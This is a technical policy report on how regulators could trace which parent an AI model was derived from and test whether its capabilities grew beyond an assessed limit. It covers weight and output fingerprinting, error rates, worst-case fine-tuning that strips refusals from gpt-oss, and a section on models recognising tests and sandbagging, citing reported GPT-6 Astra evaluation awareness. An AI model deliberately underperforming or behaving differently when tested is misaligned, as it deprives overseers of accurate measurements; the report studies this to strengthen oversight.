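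A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight in a model's file changes the hash completely, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. A developer can therefore file the hash of an unreleased model without disclosing the model, and an inspector who later receives the weights can confirm that they are the ones the developer declared.

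A hash only shows whether two files are identical. Fine-tuning a model for one step changes the hash as completely as training a new model would, so comparing hashes can't reveal an undeclared parent. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash, so a record of the hash has to name the format.

The developer would keep the full record, which may contain commercial secrets. A regulator or a model-sharing site could keep a public extract listing the parent, the method, the hashes and the date. Hugging Face could do this for the open models it hosts, but it has no access to models that companies keep on their own servers. Those would need an official register. The date is important because most tests for relatedness can't show which of two models came first.

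Existing documentation is not enough to establish which model a system was derived from. Developers usually describe an open model on a model card, a page that accompanies the weights. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) notes that model cards may omit the base model and that disclosures of training data are often incomplete.

Records can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. Researchers often use the model Pythia-2.8b-deduped to study training. According to its documentation, its developers removed duplicates from the training data. The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) strongly indicated that they had actually trained it on the version with duplicates.

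### Comparing weights

If a tester has the weights of both models, the evidence can be extremely strong. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that two models started from separate random weights. The test gives a p-value, the probability of finding a match at least as close as the one observed if the hypothesis were true.

The method relies on an arbitrary feature of neural networks. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and the network would give the same outputs if someone rearranged them along with their connections. The random starting weights largely determine which position ends up doing which job, and fine-tuning seldom changes that. The test works as follows:

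1. For each unit in one model, find the most similar unit in the same layer of the other model, using each unit only once.
2. Check whether the matched units are in the same positions. In related models they mostly are, while in unrelated models the positions agree only by chance.
3. Convert the agreement into a p-value for the layer, then combine the p-values of all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues applied this test to 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2 7B, which form 210 pairs. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs. For those that included Llama 2 itself, the p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number the software could store. Llama 2 and the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, had a p-value of 0.60, which is no evidence that they were related.

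One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2. This extra training did not weaken the result, even though it equals 37.5% of Llama 2's own training and so exceeds the European one-third threshold.

The p-values are exact only if the two models have the same design and nobody has rearranged the units after training. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues match the units twice, using two different sets of values from the same layer, and check whether the two matchings agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results over the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values. It can also be used to compare individual layers, and Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

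Shared training data does not appear to cause false positives in these tests. The researchers trained two OLMo models on the same data with the same recipe, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. After 18 billion tokens, the tests showed no convincing sign that the models were related.

*AWM* (2025) reports similarly strong results for a different comparison of weight matrices. On 150 pairs, the test detected every related model at a false-positive rate of 1%. The related models included some trained on up to 5.5 trillion more tokens and some that had undergone reinforcement learning or pruning. But 150 pairs are too few to show that false positives are very rare. Even if all 150 had been unrelated and the test had made no mistakes, the true false-positive rate could still have been about 2%.

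#### Siblings and family trees

Two models can resemble each other because one developer trained both with the same recipe. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, for example, belong to the same series, but neither is the other's parent. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models to test whether their weights can distinguish a shared recipe from a shared base. It measured the overall size of each layer's weights, as the square root of the sum of their squares, and correlated how this size varied across layers in the two models. Correlations were highest for pairs with a shared base, lower for pairs from the same series, and lowest for independent pairs.

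Chen and colleagues found that three older methods, including AWM, could detect a shared base but could not reliably distinguish models of the same series from unrelated ones. This flaw is minor for a growth limit, because enforcing one mainly requires knowing whether a model inherited its parent's weights. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses only weights to separate related from unrelated models, comparing one type of matrix that most current language models contain.

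It is harder to reconstruct a whole family tree than to tell that two models are related. Zhu and colleagues count any two models from the same root as related, so a match could mean that one descends from the other or both descend from a third. A tester can compare several relatives to find the closest, and Wu and colleagues cite a method, Model Tree Heritage Recovery, that reconstructs trees of fine-tuned models from their weights. A second measure from Chen and colleagues, which compares the directions in which weight matrices act, may help here because it varies with how much data and which method the developer used after the shared base. The dated hashes in a register would often be a simpler way to establish which model came first.

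### Using the order of the parent's training data

Many models suspected of being derived from another are available only through their developer's servers. Investigators can ask both models the same questions and compare the answers, but similar answers don't reliably indicate a shared origin. When Zhu and colleagues compared next-token probabilities, Code Llama differed more from Llama 2, the model Meta made it from, than two independently trained models differed from each other.

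Kuditipudi and colleagues use a more distinctive trace, the order of the parent's training data. A language model tends to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the parent's developer shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model has no way to reflect that order. The null hypothesis is therefore that the suspect model is independent of the parent's training run.

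The tester takes a random sample of passages from the parent's training data and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the tester adjusts for this with a reference model known to be unrelated. The tester then correlates the adjusted probabilities with the passages' positions in the training order. If the training data was shuffled randomly, the p-value is exact whatever the data contained, so the tester can choose the false-positive rate in advance.

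The correlations are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages is only one standard error from zero and could easily be chance, but over a million passages it is ten standard errors from zero.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other developers had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. They queried 100,000 tokens for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, raising their losses from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6.

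Extensive further training makes the trace fainter but does not necessarily erase it. The researchers tested the final versions of two OLMo models against the order of their first pass through the data. After 544 billion more training tokens, the test still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ with 64 million query tokens. After 2.3 trillion more, it required 256 million query tokens to get below 10⁻⁴.

The test works even if the suspect model's server returns only text, because the tester can estimate the probabilities from the answers. It is much weaker if the tester can't query the suspect model and has only some text the model may have generated. In experiments with very small models, a few hundred tokens were enough to recognise an unmodified model, but fine-tuning the model on just 1% as many documents as its original training used made the method ineffective.

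The main practical obstacle is that someone must disclose the order of the parent's training data, which many developers keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A registry could hold this information confidentially and run the test itself.

### Comparing chosen answers

Other tests don't need the training data. The tester finds questions on which the parent behaves unusually and checks whether the suspect does the same.

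*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMPrint, which uses about 300 prompts built so that the parent slightly prefers one word over another. A derived model usually keeps these preferences. The method was tested on 463 models with further training and 230 quantised ones, all derived from five base models. Using only the models' text output, it detected 87 to 96% of the further-trained models and 81 to 98% of the quantised ones, depending on the base. The false-positive rate never exceeded 1.5%. Most of the models it missed had become much worse at general tasks.

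*STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) introduces a method, also called Stemma, that uses multiple-choice questions the parent gets wrong. A shared mistake is better evidence of descent than a shared correct answer, because any competent model may know the correct answer. The method picks 40 questions from a pool of 3,000. On each one, the parent gives the same wrong answer however the options are ordered, prefers that answer by a clear margin, and disagrees with an unrelated model. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B matched that parent on 10.

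Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs. The result held up when they varied instructions and settings a company might change when offering a model to customers. Checking one suspect model took 38 seconds.

On the same set of models, LLMPrint detected 7.1% of the related pairs at that false-positive rate, and ZeroPrint, the method from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), detected 19.4%. Much of the gap with Stemma arose because the testers often used plain text to build the parent's fingerprint but a chat format to question the suspect. When they used plain text for both, the best rival method detected 81.6%, close to Stemma's 89.8%.

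A published error rate applies to the models and conditions tested, and it may be very different elsewhere. A regulator would have to measure it again with the kinds of models and access it expects in practice. Shared test sets would help. *Reading Between the Lines* uses one called LeafBench, with 149 models and deployments that include fine-tuning, merging and distillation.

#### When shared data looks like descent

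TokenPrint shows the main danger of relying on outputs. It gives each model 250 short prompts, such as the start of a sentence about a capital city, and records the 20 tokens the model ranks as most likely to come next. The score is the average overlap between two models' lists. The table gives some of the results for 32 open models from nine families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The corrected score removes overlap that would occur even between lists for different prompts.

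| Relationship | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned from a documented base | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that share only their training data look at least as closely related as a parent and its child. The first two rows are based on three pairs each, so their order could change, but the pattern also appeared in models that other organisations trained on the same data. A company that innocently used a popular public dataset could therefore seem to have copied another company's model. The weight-based tests did not produce this error for the two OLMo copies.

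Wu and colleagues don't set a threshold for declaring two models related, because the scores for different relationships overlap. TokenPrint therefore has no single false-positive rate. It ranks a pair from the same family above a pair from different families 86% of the time. Wu and colleagues recommend using it to narrow a list of candidates before closer tests.

### Provenance sets

A tester who suspects that a model has an undeclared parent, but doesn't know which, has to compare it with many candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats these comparisons as one problem instead of a series of separate tests. Its procedure measures how far the suspect's answers are from each candidate's, then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, it moves that candidate into the provenance set and repeats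 the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate is closer than chance would explain.

With enough prompts, the set should include every true ancestor among the candidates at least 95% of the time, or at another rate the tester chooses. Qiu and colleagues tested this on 455 models of up to 3 billion parameters, using 100,000 prompts. When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members.

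That guarantee is about not missing an ancestor. It gives less protection to a developer whose model merely resembles someone else's, because the procedure assumes that unrelated candidates are all equally far from the suspect, which won't hold when two models are trained on similar data. Qiu and colleagues found that models from the same family sometimes caused errors. The procedure also can't find a parent that isn't among the candidates, such as a company's unreleased model.

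### Merged, expanded and distilled models

A merged model should match every parent whose weights went into it. *SELF* (2025), another weight-based method, correctly linked the merged model EvoLLM-jp-7B to its parents. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test also worked on models that average the weights of several fine-tuned versions. Stemma's test set includes merged models, but its published accuracy combines them with other kinds of model. After finding the parents, a regulator would still need to identify the latest assessed ancestor they all share, which requires a family tree of models or good records.

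Expanding a model makes it harder to compare with its parent because the two networks no longer have the same layers. Some methods can't compare models of different depths, and according to Chen and colleagues, HuRef (2024) is one of them. Comparing individual layers helps, since copied layers should still resemble the originals. AWM detected models that their developers had upcycled into mixtures of experts. *FNF* (2026) uses SOLAR-10.7B as a test case, whose developers expanded Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48.

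*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) alleges that Huawei made its Pangu Pro MoE by expanding ("upcycling") Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei was said to have trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. The evidence is a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' attention weights, far above what the paper found for other pairs of models. The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but its strength as evidence depends on how often unrelated models score as high, and a comparison with a limited number of other models can't establish that rate.

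Distillation is the hardest case. Zhu and colleagues define a student as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights, so their test should find no link between them even if the student learned everything from that teacher. If the student began as a fine-tuned copy of another model, a weight-based test can identify that model but not the teacher.

The same distinction applies to TokenPrint's results on five models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. TokenPrint ranked the correct starting model first in one case and second in the other four, but these results don't show whether it could have identified R1 as the teacher. Wu and colleagues mention separate methods for testing a named teacher and student. Without a suspected pair to test, a regulator would depend mainly on the developer's data records and audits of the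 training logs.

### A 1% error rate over 10,000 models

A false-positive rate of 1% may be too high for a regulator searching a large collection of models for undeclared descendants of one powerful model. If it tests 10,000 unrelated models, it should expect to flag 100 of them by mistake.

Suppose the collection also contains 20 true descendants. If the test detects 87.8% of them, as Stemma did, it finds about 18. Only 15% of the 118 models it flags are descendants, so an accusation based on the test alone would usually be wrong.

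The same test is much more useful after other evidence has narrowed the search. If the regulator first uses release dates, model sizes and documentation to cut the list to 100 models, including the same 20 descendants, it should expect about one false positive. Roughly 95% of the flagged models would then be descendants.

The regulator needs a false-positive rate no higher than 0.01% to expect no more than one mistake among 10,000 unrelated models. Current test sets are far too small to demonstrate that. Stemma's has 672 unrelated pairs, so a single error would put the measured rate at about 0.15%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 unrelated pairs without one error.

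Exact p-values avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on a test set. The usual correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of models tested. After a search of 10,000 models, a p-value of 10⁻⁸ becomes 10⁻⁴, which is still strong evidence, but one of 10⁻⁴ becomes 1, which is no evidence. A sensible procedure would screen many models with a quick comparison of answers, then require the weights or the parent's training order for the few that look suspicious. Repeating the quick comparison would help much less, since a model that resembles another because of shared data will probably do so again.

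Mistakes accumulate in the same way when a tester compares one model with many possible parents. With 50 unrelated candidates and a 1% false-match rate for each, the chance of at least one false match is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) if the errors are independent. Qiu and colleagues observed this problem in several methods that test one pair of models at a time.

The number of descendants that tests miss is harder to estimate. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that most evaluations test models only after fine-tuning, when detection is considerably easier, which may give a false sense of safety. Most of the tests also depend on the assumption that nobody has tried to defeat them, and a determined developer could make many of them less reliable.

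### What a match can prove

A very small p-value from comparing two models' weights is close to proof that they share an origin. The probability that the developer is innocent also depends on the other evidence, so it differs from the p-value, but the difference hardly matters when the p-value is 10⁻³⁰⁷. A high similarity score from comparing outputs is much weaker evidence and mainly justifies asking for more. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use Stemma as the only basis for enforcement, and that investigators should consider it alongside documentation, licences and development records.

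The fact that a system was derived from another model doesn't by itself show that anyone broke a rule. The licence may allow the modification, and the developer may have declared it. A match between two models also doesn't identify who made the modification, since a company may have bought or downloaded a model that someone else had already fine-tuned.

None of these tests measures how far capability has grown. Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from Llama 2 on conversations, gave the same p-value as Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion extra tokens. If o3 does share a base model with GPT-4o, comparing their weights would probably link them as firmly as it would link GPT-4o to a quantised copy of itself, even though o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o and the copy is not.

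## Testing whether a derived model stays within its parent's scope

Applying a growth limit requires comparing the derived model with its parent, or with an earlier ancestor if that was the last one assessed, and showing that its abilities have not risen too far. The closest existing rule is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers of models with systemic risk can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its requirements are lighter when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

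### The "similarly safe or safer" provision

The earlier model has to be a safe reference model. It must either have been on the market already when the code came out in July 2025, or have had a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, with the report received by the AI Office. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The code assumes that developers know their own models this well. For another company's model, the developer needs the weights and everything else a full assessment would require, so a firm that has only downloaded an open model may be unable to use the provision.

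The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question, such as help with chemical weapons:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
- The developer knows of no difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has increased.

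The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk. It must also leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

A developer that meets the conditions does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, send the AI Office an updated report every six months, or publish a summary of that report. The exemption from six-monthly updates applies only if the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, also exempts the developer from bringing in independent evaluators before release. The developer must still carry out its own assessment and explain to the AI Office why the comparison is justified. If the reference model loses its status,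 the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* calls this clause "pretty broad ranging". It would be too loose to serve as a growth limit. A model released before July 2025 can be a reference even if nobody assessed it properly. The code also doesn't clearly prevent a model that used the exemptions from becoming the reference for the next one, so minor gains could add up without outside testing. It gives no figure for a negligible margin of error and no minimum number of test questions.

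### A procedure for the comparison

A stricter comparison could go as follows:

1. Identify the exact versions of both models by their hashes.
2. List the capabilities that the parent's assessment covered, and choose a separate test for each dangerous one.
3. For each test, fix a margin, meaning the largest rise that the rule will tolerate.
4. Give both models the same tools, computing budget and effort at elicitation.
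5. Ask both models the same questions and compare their answers question by question.
6. Accept the derived model only if the results show that the rise on every test is below its margin.

The first step can be difficult even when a provider publishes safety comparisons between versions of its models, as *Silent Updates* (2026) found six of nine AI providers do. The provider may also offer a model under a name that always points to the latest version, so two people who test the model under that name a month apart may be testing different weights.

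The list in the second step should include safeguards as well as skills. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Two of the rises, 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, were too large to attribute to chance. The newer models were not necessarily derived from the older ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that a parent's good behaviour carries over.

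A developer also has to decide when to run the comparison. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the code, suggests lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools. If those tests showed a material change, the developer would run a full assessment.

#### Why the margin comes first

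If testers choose the margin after seeing the results, they can always choose one that the model passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a bound calculated from the data shows only which effects the test has ruled out, and that someone has to judge beforehand how large a remaining effect is an acceptable risk. For example, if the parent scored 10 points below the level at which its assessors would have demanded stronger safeguards, a margin of 5 points would leave some room for error.

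Developers seldom do this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, usually a quantised one, was as good as the original. No claim came with a numerical margin set in advance or with question-by-question results for the tasks it was based on.

### What 500 questions can show

Suppose a test has 500 questions, and the parent gets 40% right and the derived model 45%. Some of that difference may be luck. The usual measure of luck is the standard error, roughly the amount by which the result would typically vary if the tester drew a fresh set of questions. By the formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error of the difference between two separately tested models is

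√(0.40 × 0.60 / 500 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 500) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 11.1. The tester can't distinguish the five-point rise from chance, and can't rule out a rise of 10 points either.

With about 750 questions, an observed rise of five points would just reach the usual standard of significance. The tester would need about 1,500 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point rise.

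It is usually cheaper to pair the answers. If both models answer the same questions, many of the questions are easy for both or hard for both, and these contribute nothing to the difference. Suppose the derived model gets 45 questions right that the parent got wrong, and gets 20 wrong that the parent got right. The net gain is still 25 questions, or 5 points. The standard error now depends on the 65 questions where the models disagree, which are 13% of the test:

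√((0.13 − 0.05²) / 500) ≈ 0.016

The interval shrinks to between 1.9 and 8.1 points, so the rise is very probably real.

#### Showing that the rise is small

A derived model may show a real rise over its parent and still be within the limit. *NOLLI* (2026), which tested models on puzzles in English and Korean, set a margin of 10 points for the difference between the languages. It found a statistically detectable difference for four of twelve models, but the largest was 4.8 points, well inside the margin.

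The reverse mistake, in which a developer finds no significant difference between two models and reports that nothing has changed, is more dangerous for a growth limit. With only 100 unpaired questions, a test would miss a true rise from 40% to 50% about 70% of the time. A rule that accepted "no significant difference" would therefore give developers an incentive to run small tests.

The margin test avoids this by assuming that the rise is too large unless there is enough evidence against it. The tester calculates an upper bound for the rise, 1.645 standard errors above the observed value, and passes the model if the bound is below the margin. A model whose true rise equals the margin then has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. In the paired example, the bound is 5 + 1.645 × 1.6, or 7.6 points, so the derived model would pass with a margin of 8 points but not with a margin of 5. Failing would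 not prove that the model had exceeded the limit, and the developer could then add questions or ask for a full assessment.

Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed. Adapted for a model whose ability has truly risen, it is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / (m − r)²

where d is the share of questions on which the models disagree, m is the margin and r is the true rise. The 0.842 gives a compliant model an 80% chance of passing. For a margin of 5 points and disagreement on 13% of questions, the formula gives these results:

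| True rise | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 320 |
| 1 point | 500 |
| 2 points | 890 |
| 3 points | 2,000 |
| 4 points | 8,000 |

Clearing a model therefore takes little testing if it has barely improved and a great deal if it is close to the limit. That seems reasonable, since a developer whose model is close to the limit can opt for the full assessment instead.

The number of questions a test needs depends more on how often the two models disagree than on how hard the test is. For a margin of 2 points and no true difference between the models, Singh calculates that MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, needs 2,164 questions, while GPQA, a harder science test, needs only 749. MMLU needs more because the compressed models disagreed with their originals more often on it. Halving the margin quadruples these numbers. Fine-tuning probably causes more disagreement than compression, so a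 tester should measure the disagreement rate in a short trial before deciding how many questions the full test needs.

#### Small tests and optimistic error bars

Tests of dangerous skills are often much shorter than this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used one with 52 questions about faults in laboratory procedures. If two models disagreed on 13% of the questions, the margin would have to be at least about 12 points for an unchanged model to pass reliably. A regulator can't easily get a thousand more questions, because experts wrote these from procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online.

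Repeating each question is only a partial remedy, because a test of 52 questions still covers only 52 problems however often the model answers them. It does reduce noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the randomness in a model's answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging over many answers can make much smaller differences detectable. In an example from Miller, taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance. He advises against reducing the noise by turning down the setting that makes answers random, because that changes the behaviour under test.

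Reported standard errors can also be too small. Questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, and on one reading test Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The correct standard error would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one, enough to reverse many verdicts. The same paper describes two checks. The tester can compare a model with itself, which should show no change, and with a version known to differ, which should show a change.

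A rule that tests many skills would fail a lot of harmless models unless it also required longer tests. If a harmless model must pass ten independent tests and has an 80% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all ten is only 11%. To raise that to 80%, each test would need about 2.2 times as many questions.

### Equal conditions for both models

Small differences in test procedure can affect a score more than anything the developer did to the model. Singh changed only the program that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the same model's score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A tester therefore has to rerun the parent rather than rely on the score published with its release.

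The EU code's standard for elicitation, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires testers to at least match what a model's likely misusers could get out of it, and to test the model with the tools and software that people are expected to use with it. Testers can do this by allowing more computation per answer, adding tools, improving the prompts and fine-tuning the model. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' practices with this standard and records methods such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts per task in some tests on weapons.

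Testers can compare the two models under equal conditions without using identical prompts. A prompt written for the derived model may suit the parent badly and make the growth look larger than it is. It would be fairer to give testers the same amount of time and money for each model and let them find the prompts that work best for it.

Refusals can distort the comparison in either direction. If the parent refuses to answer questions about pathogens and the derived model does not, a simple score rises sharply, even though the derived model may have no new knowledge. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes a passage saying that OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating a model. The commentary suggests that the few large gains in GPT-6 Astra's biology results come from this adjustment. Counting refusals as correct gives a sensible upper bound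 for one model but works badly for comparing two. Suppose a parent answers 40% of questions correctly and refuses 30%, which counts as 70%, and a derived model answers 60% correctly and refuses none. The score falls by 10 points, even if training taught the derived model a lot. A better method is to remove the refusal behavior from both models before testing them.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

Because elicitation can include fine-tuning, testers have to separate skills that fine-tuning reveals from skills it adds. In the most detailed experiment on this, from August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before the company published its weights. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

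The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general tests such as GPQA stayed roughly the same. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from several specialist collections, including laboratory procedures with errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

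The biology scores rose substantially. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model fell short of the experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. In tests by the outside biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as OpenAI's o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the removal of refusals and to the browser, so the training mainly made existing knowledge usable.

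In cybersecurity, the training had little effect. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. On a harder test that required breaking into a simulated network, all the models scored zero without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which more hacking practice did not fix. Supervised fine-tuning and extra attempts added at most four points.

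OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in either field. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release the parent model.

#### How far the result carries over

gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning, so Wallace and colleagues expected targeted gains and no dramatic change in general ability. A parent without that training has much more room to improve, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests. The experiment also left out further pretraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original data, and restoring it might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. Wallace and colleagues list other limits too, including small training sets and fairly simple supporting software.

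OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way, so the comparison was unequal. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which is the safer direction for an error before a release. In a growth test, the same inequality would overstate the rise if testers worked harder on the derived model than on the parent, and understate it if they did the reverse.

The cybersecurity result is also an outdated guide to what fine-tuning can do. By late 2026 the strongest models were far better than o3 at cybersecurity, and the same training may improve a strong parent much more than a weak one. Later work has focused more on when to repeat such tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison made at release can't establish how much harm a model may cause later. It proposes "delta evaluation triggers", which are predefined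 changes that would prompt a new test, and observes that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing models.

That framework and OpenAI both compare a model with what people can already get elsewhere, not with its parent. A gain over the parent matters less if the derived model is still weaker than several free alternatives. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with rivals, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

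Worst-case fine-tuning could also make a growth limit easier to apply. If assessors fine-tuned the parent for a dangerous skill before approving it, they would know roughly what level of that skill a capable modifier could reach. A later model that stayed below that level on the same test would be within the assessed scope, even if it scored far above the parent as released. Many ordinary modifications would then need no new assessment, as long as nobody had found a much better training method in the meantime.

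### Why a general score can stay flat

gpt-oss also shows how a dangerous skill can rise without much change in general scores. Removing refusals doesn't alter what a model knows about physics or law, so a general test has little reason to register it.

A general test can also miss a new skill if losses elsewhere offset the gain. Suppose a test has 5,000 questions, 100 of them on chemistry, and fine-tuning raises the chemistry score from 30% to 60%, a gain of 30 questions. If the model forgets the answers to 30 of the other 4,900, its total score does not change. A composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can miss a narrow skill in the same way.

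Such cancellation is common in Singh's data. Among 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, the typical share of questions that only one model got right was about five times the change in the total score. The totals were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Most of these changes were probably harmless. But a tester who sees only the totals can't tell whether the new correct answers are scattered at random or concentrated in one dangerous subject, so a rule should require developers to hand over the results for each question.

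### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model does its best. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A larger test doesn't solve this, because it only measures the misleading score more precisely. Suppose the parent scores 40% and the derived model could score 55%, but it deliberately fails a fifth of the questions it could have answered and so scores 44%. If the test has 10,000 questions and the two models' results differ on 20% of them, the upper bound on the rise is 4.7 points. The derived model then passes a 5-point margin, although its true rise is 15 points.

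Models already commonly recognized when they were being tested in 2025. Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. Newer models have made the problem harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks how often the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card, released in November, reports more signs that the model knew it was being tested, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

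A model that recognises a test may still try its hardest rather than sandbag. But Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI wrote of covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra that "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that the model was already underperforming on safety-related tasks.

If the parent and derived model underperform to the same degree, part of the error cancels when their scores are compared. There is little reason to expect this, however, because further training for capability can make a model reason more about how it will be graded, so the derived model may be more likely to underperform deliberately. The test would then understate the growth in capability. If the parent underperforms more, the test overstates the growth, which is unfair to the developer but less dangerous.

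The EU code requires testers to minimise such deception. They can disguise tests as ordinary work, read the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, and fine-tune both models on correct answers to similar questions. Fine-tuning may recover a skill that a model was withholding or teach one it lacked, but comparing the models is still informative if both get the same treatment. None of these methods can reliably rule out sandbagging by a model that hides its reasoning.

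Testers should also investigate scores that are unexpectedly low. A growth limit allows ability to fall, so a tester might approve a model that scores below its parent. But if a developer has trained a model on 10 billion tokens of chemistry and its chemistry score has dropped, the training may have failed, or the model may be performing below its real ability. The rule should require testers to treat that result as unexplained until someone has checked what the training did.

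## Checking the training record and the compute reported

Tests on weights can show that a model came from a particular parent, but not how its developer trained it afterwards. To learn that, an inspector needs the developer's record of the further training and a way to check whether the record is true. Anyone with the computing bills can already do a rough check by arithmetic. Researchers have proposed stronger methods, but they have shown some working only on fairly small models and have not built others yet.

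### Two ways to estimate compute

One method starts from the model's design and uses the formula of six operations per parameter per token. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

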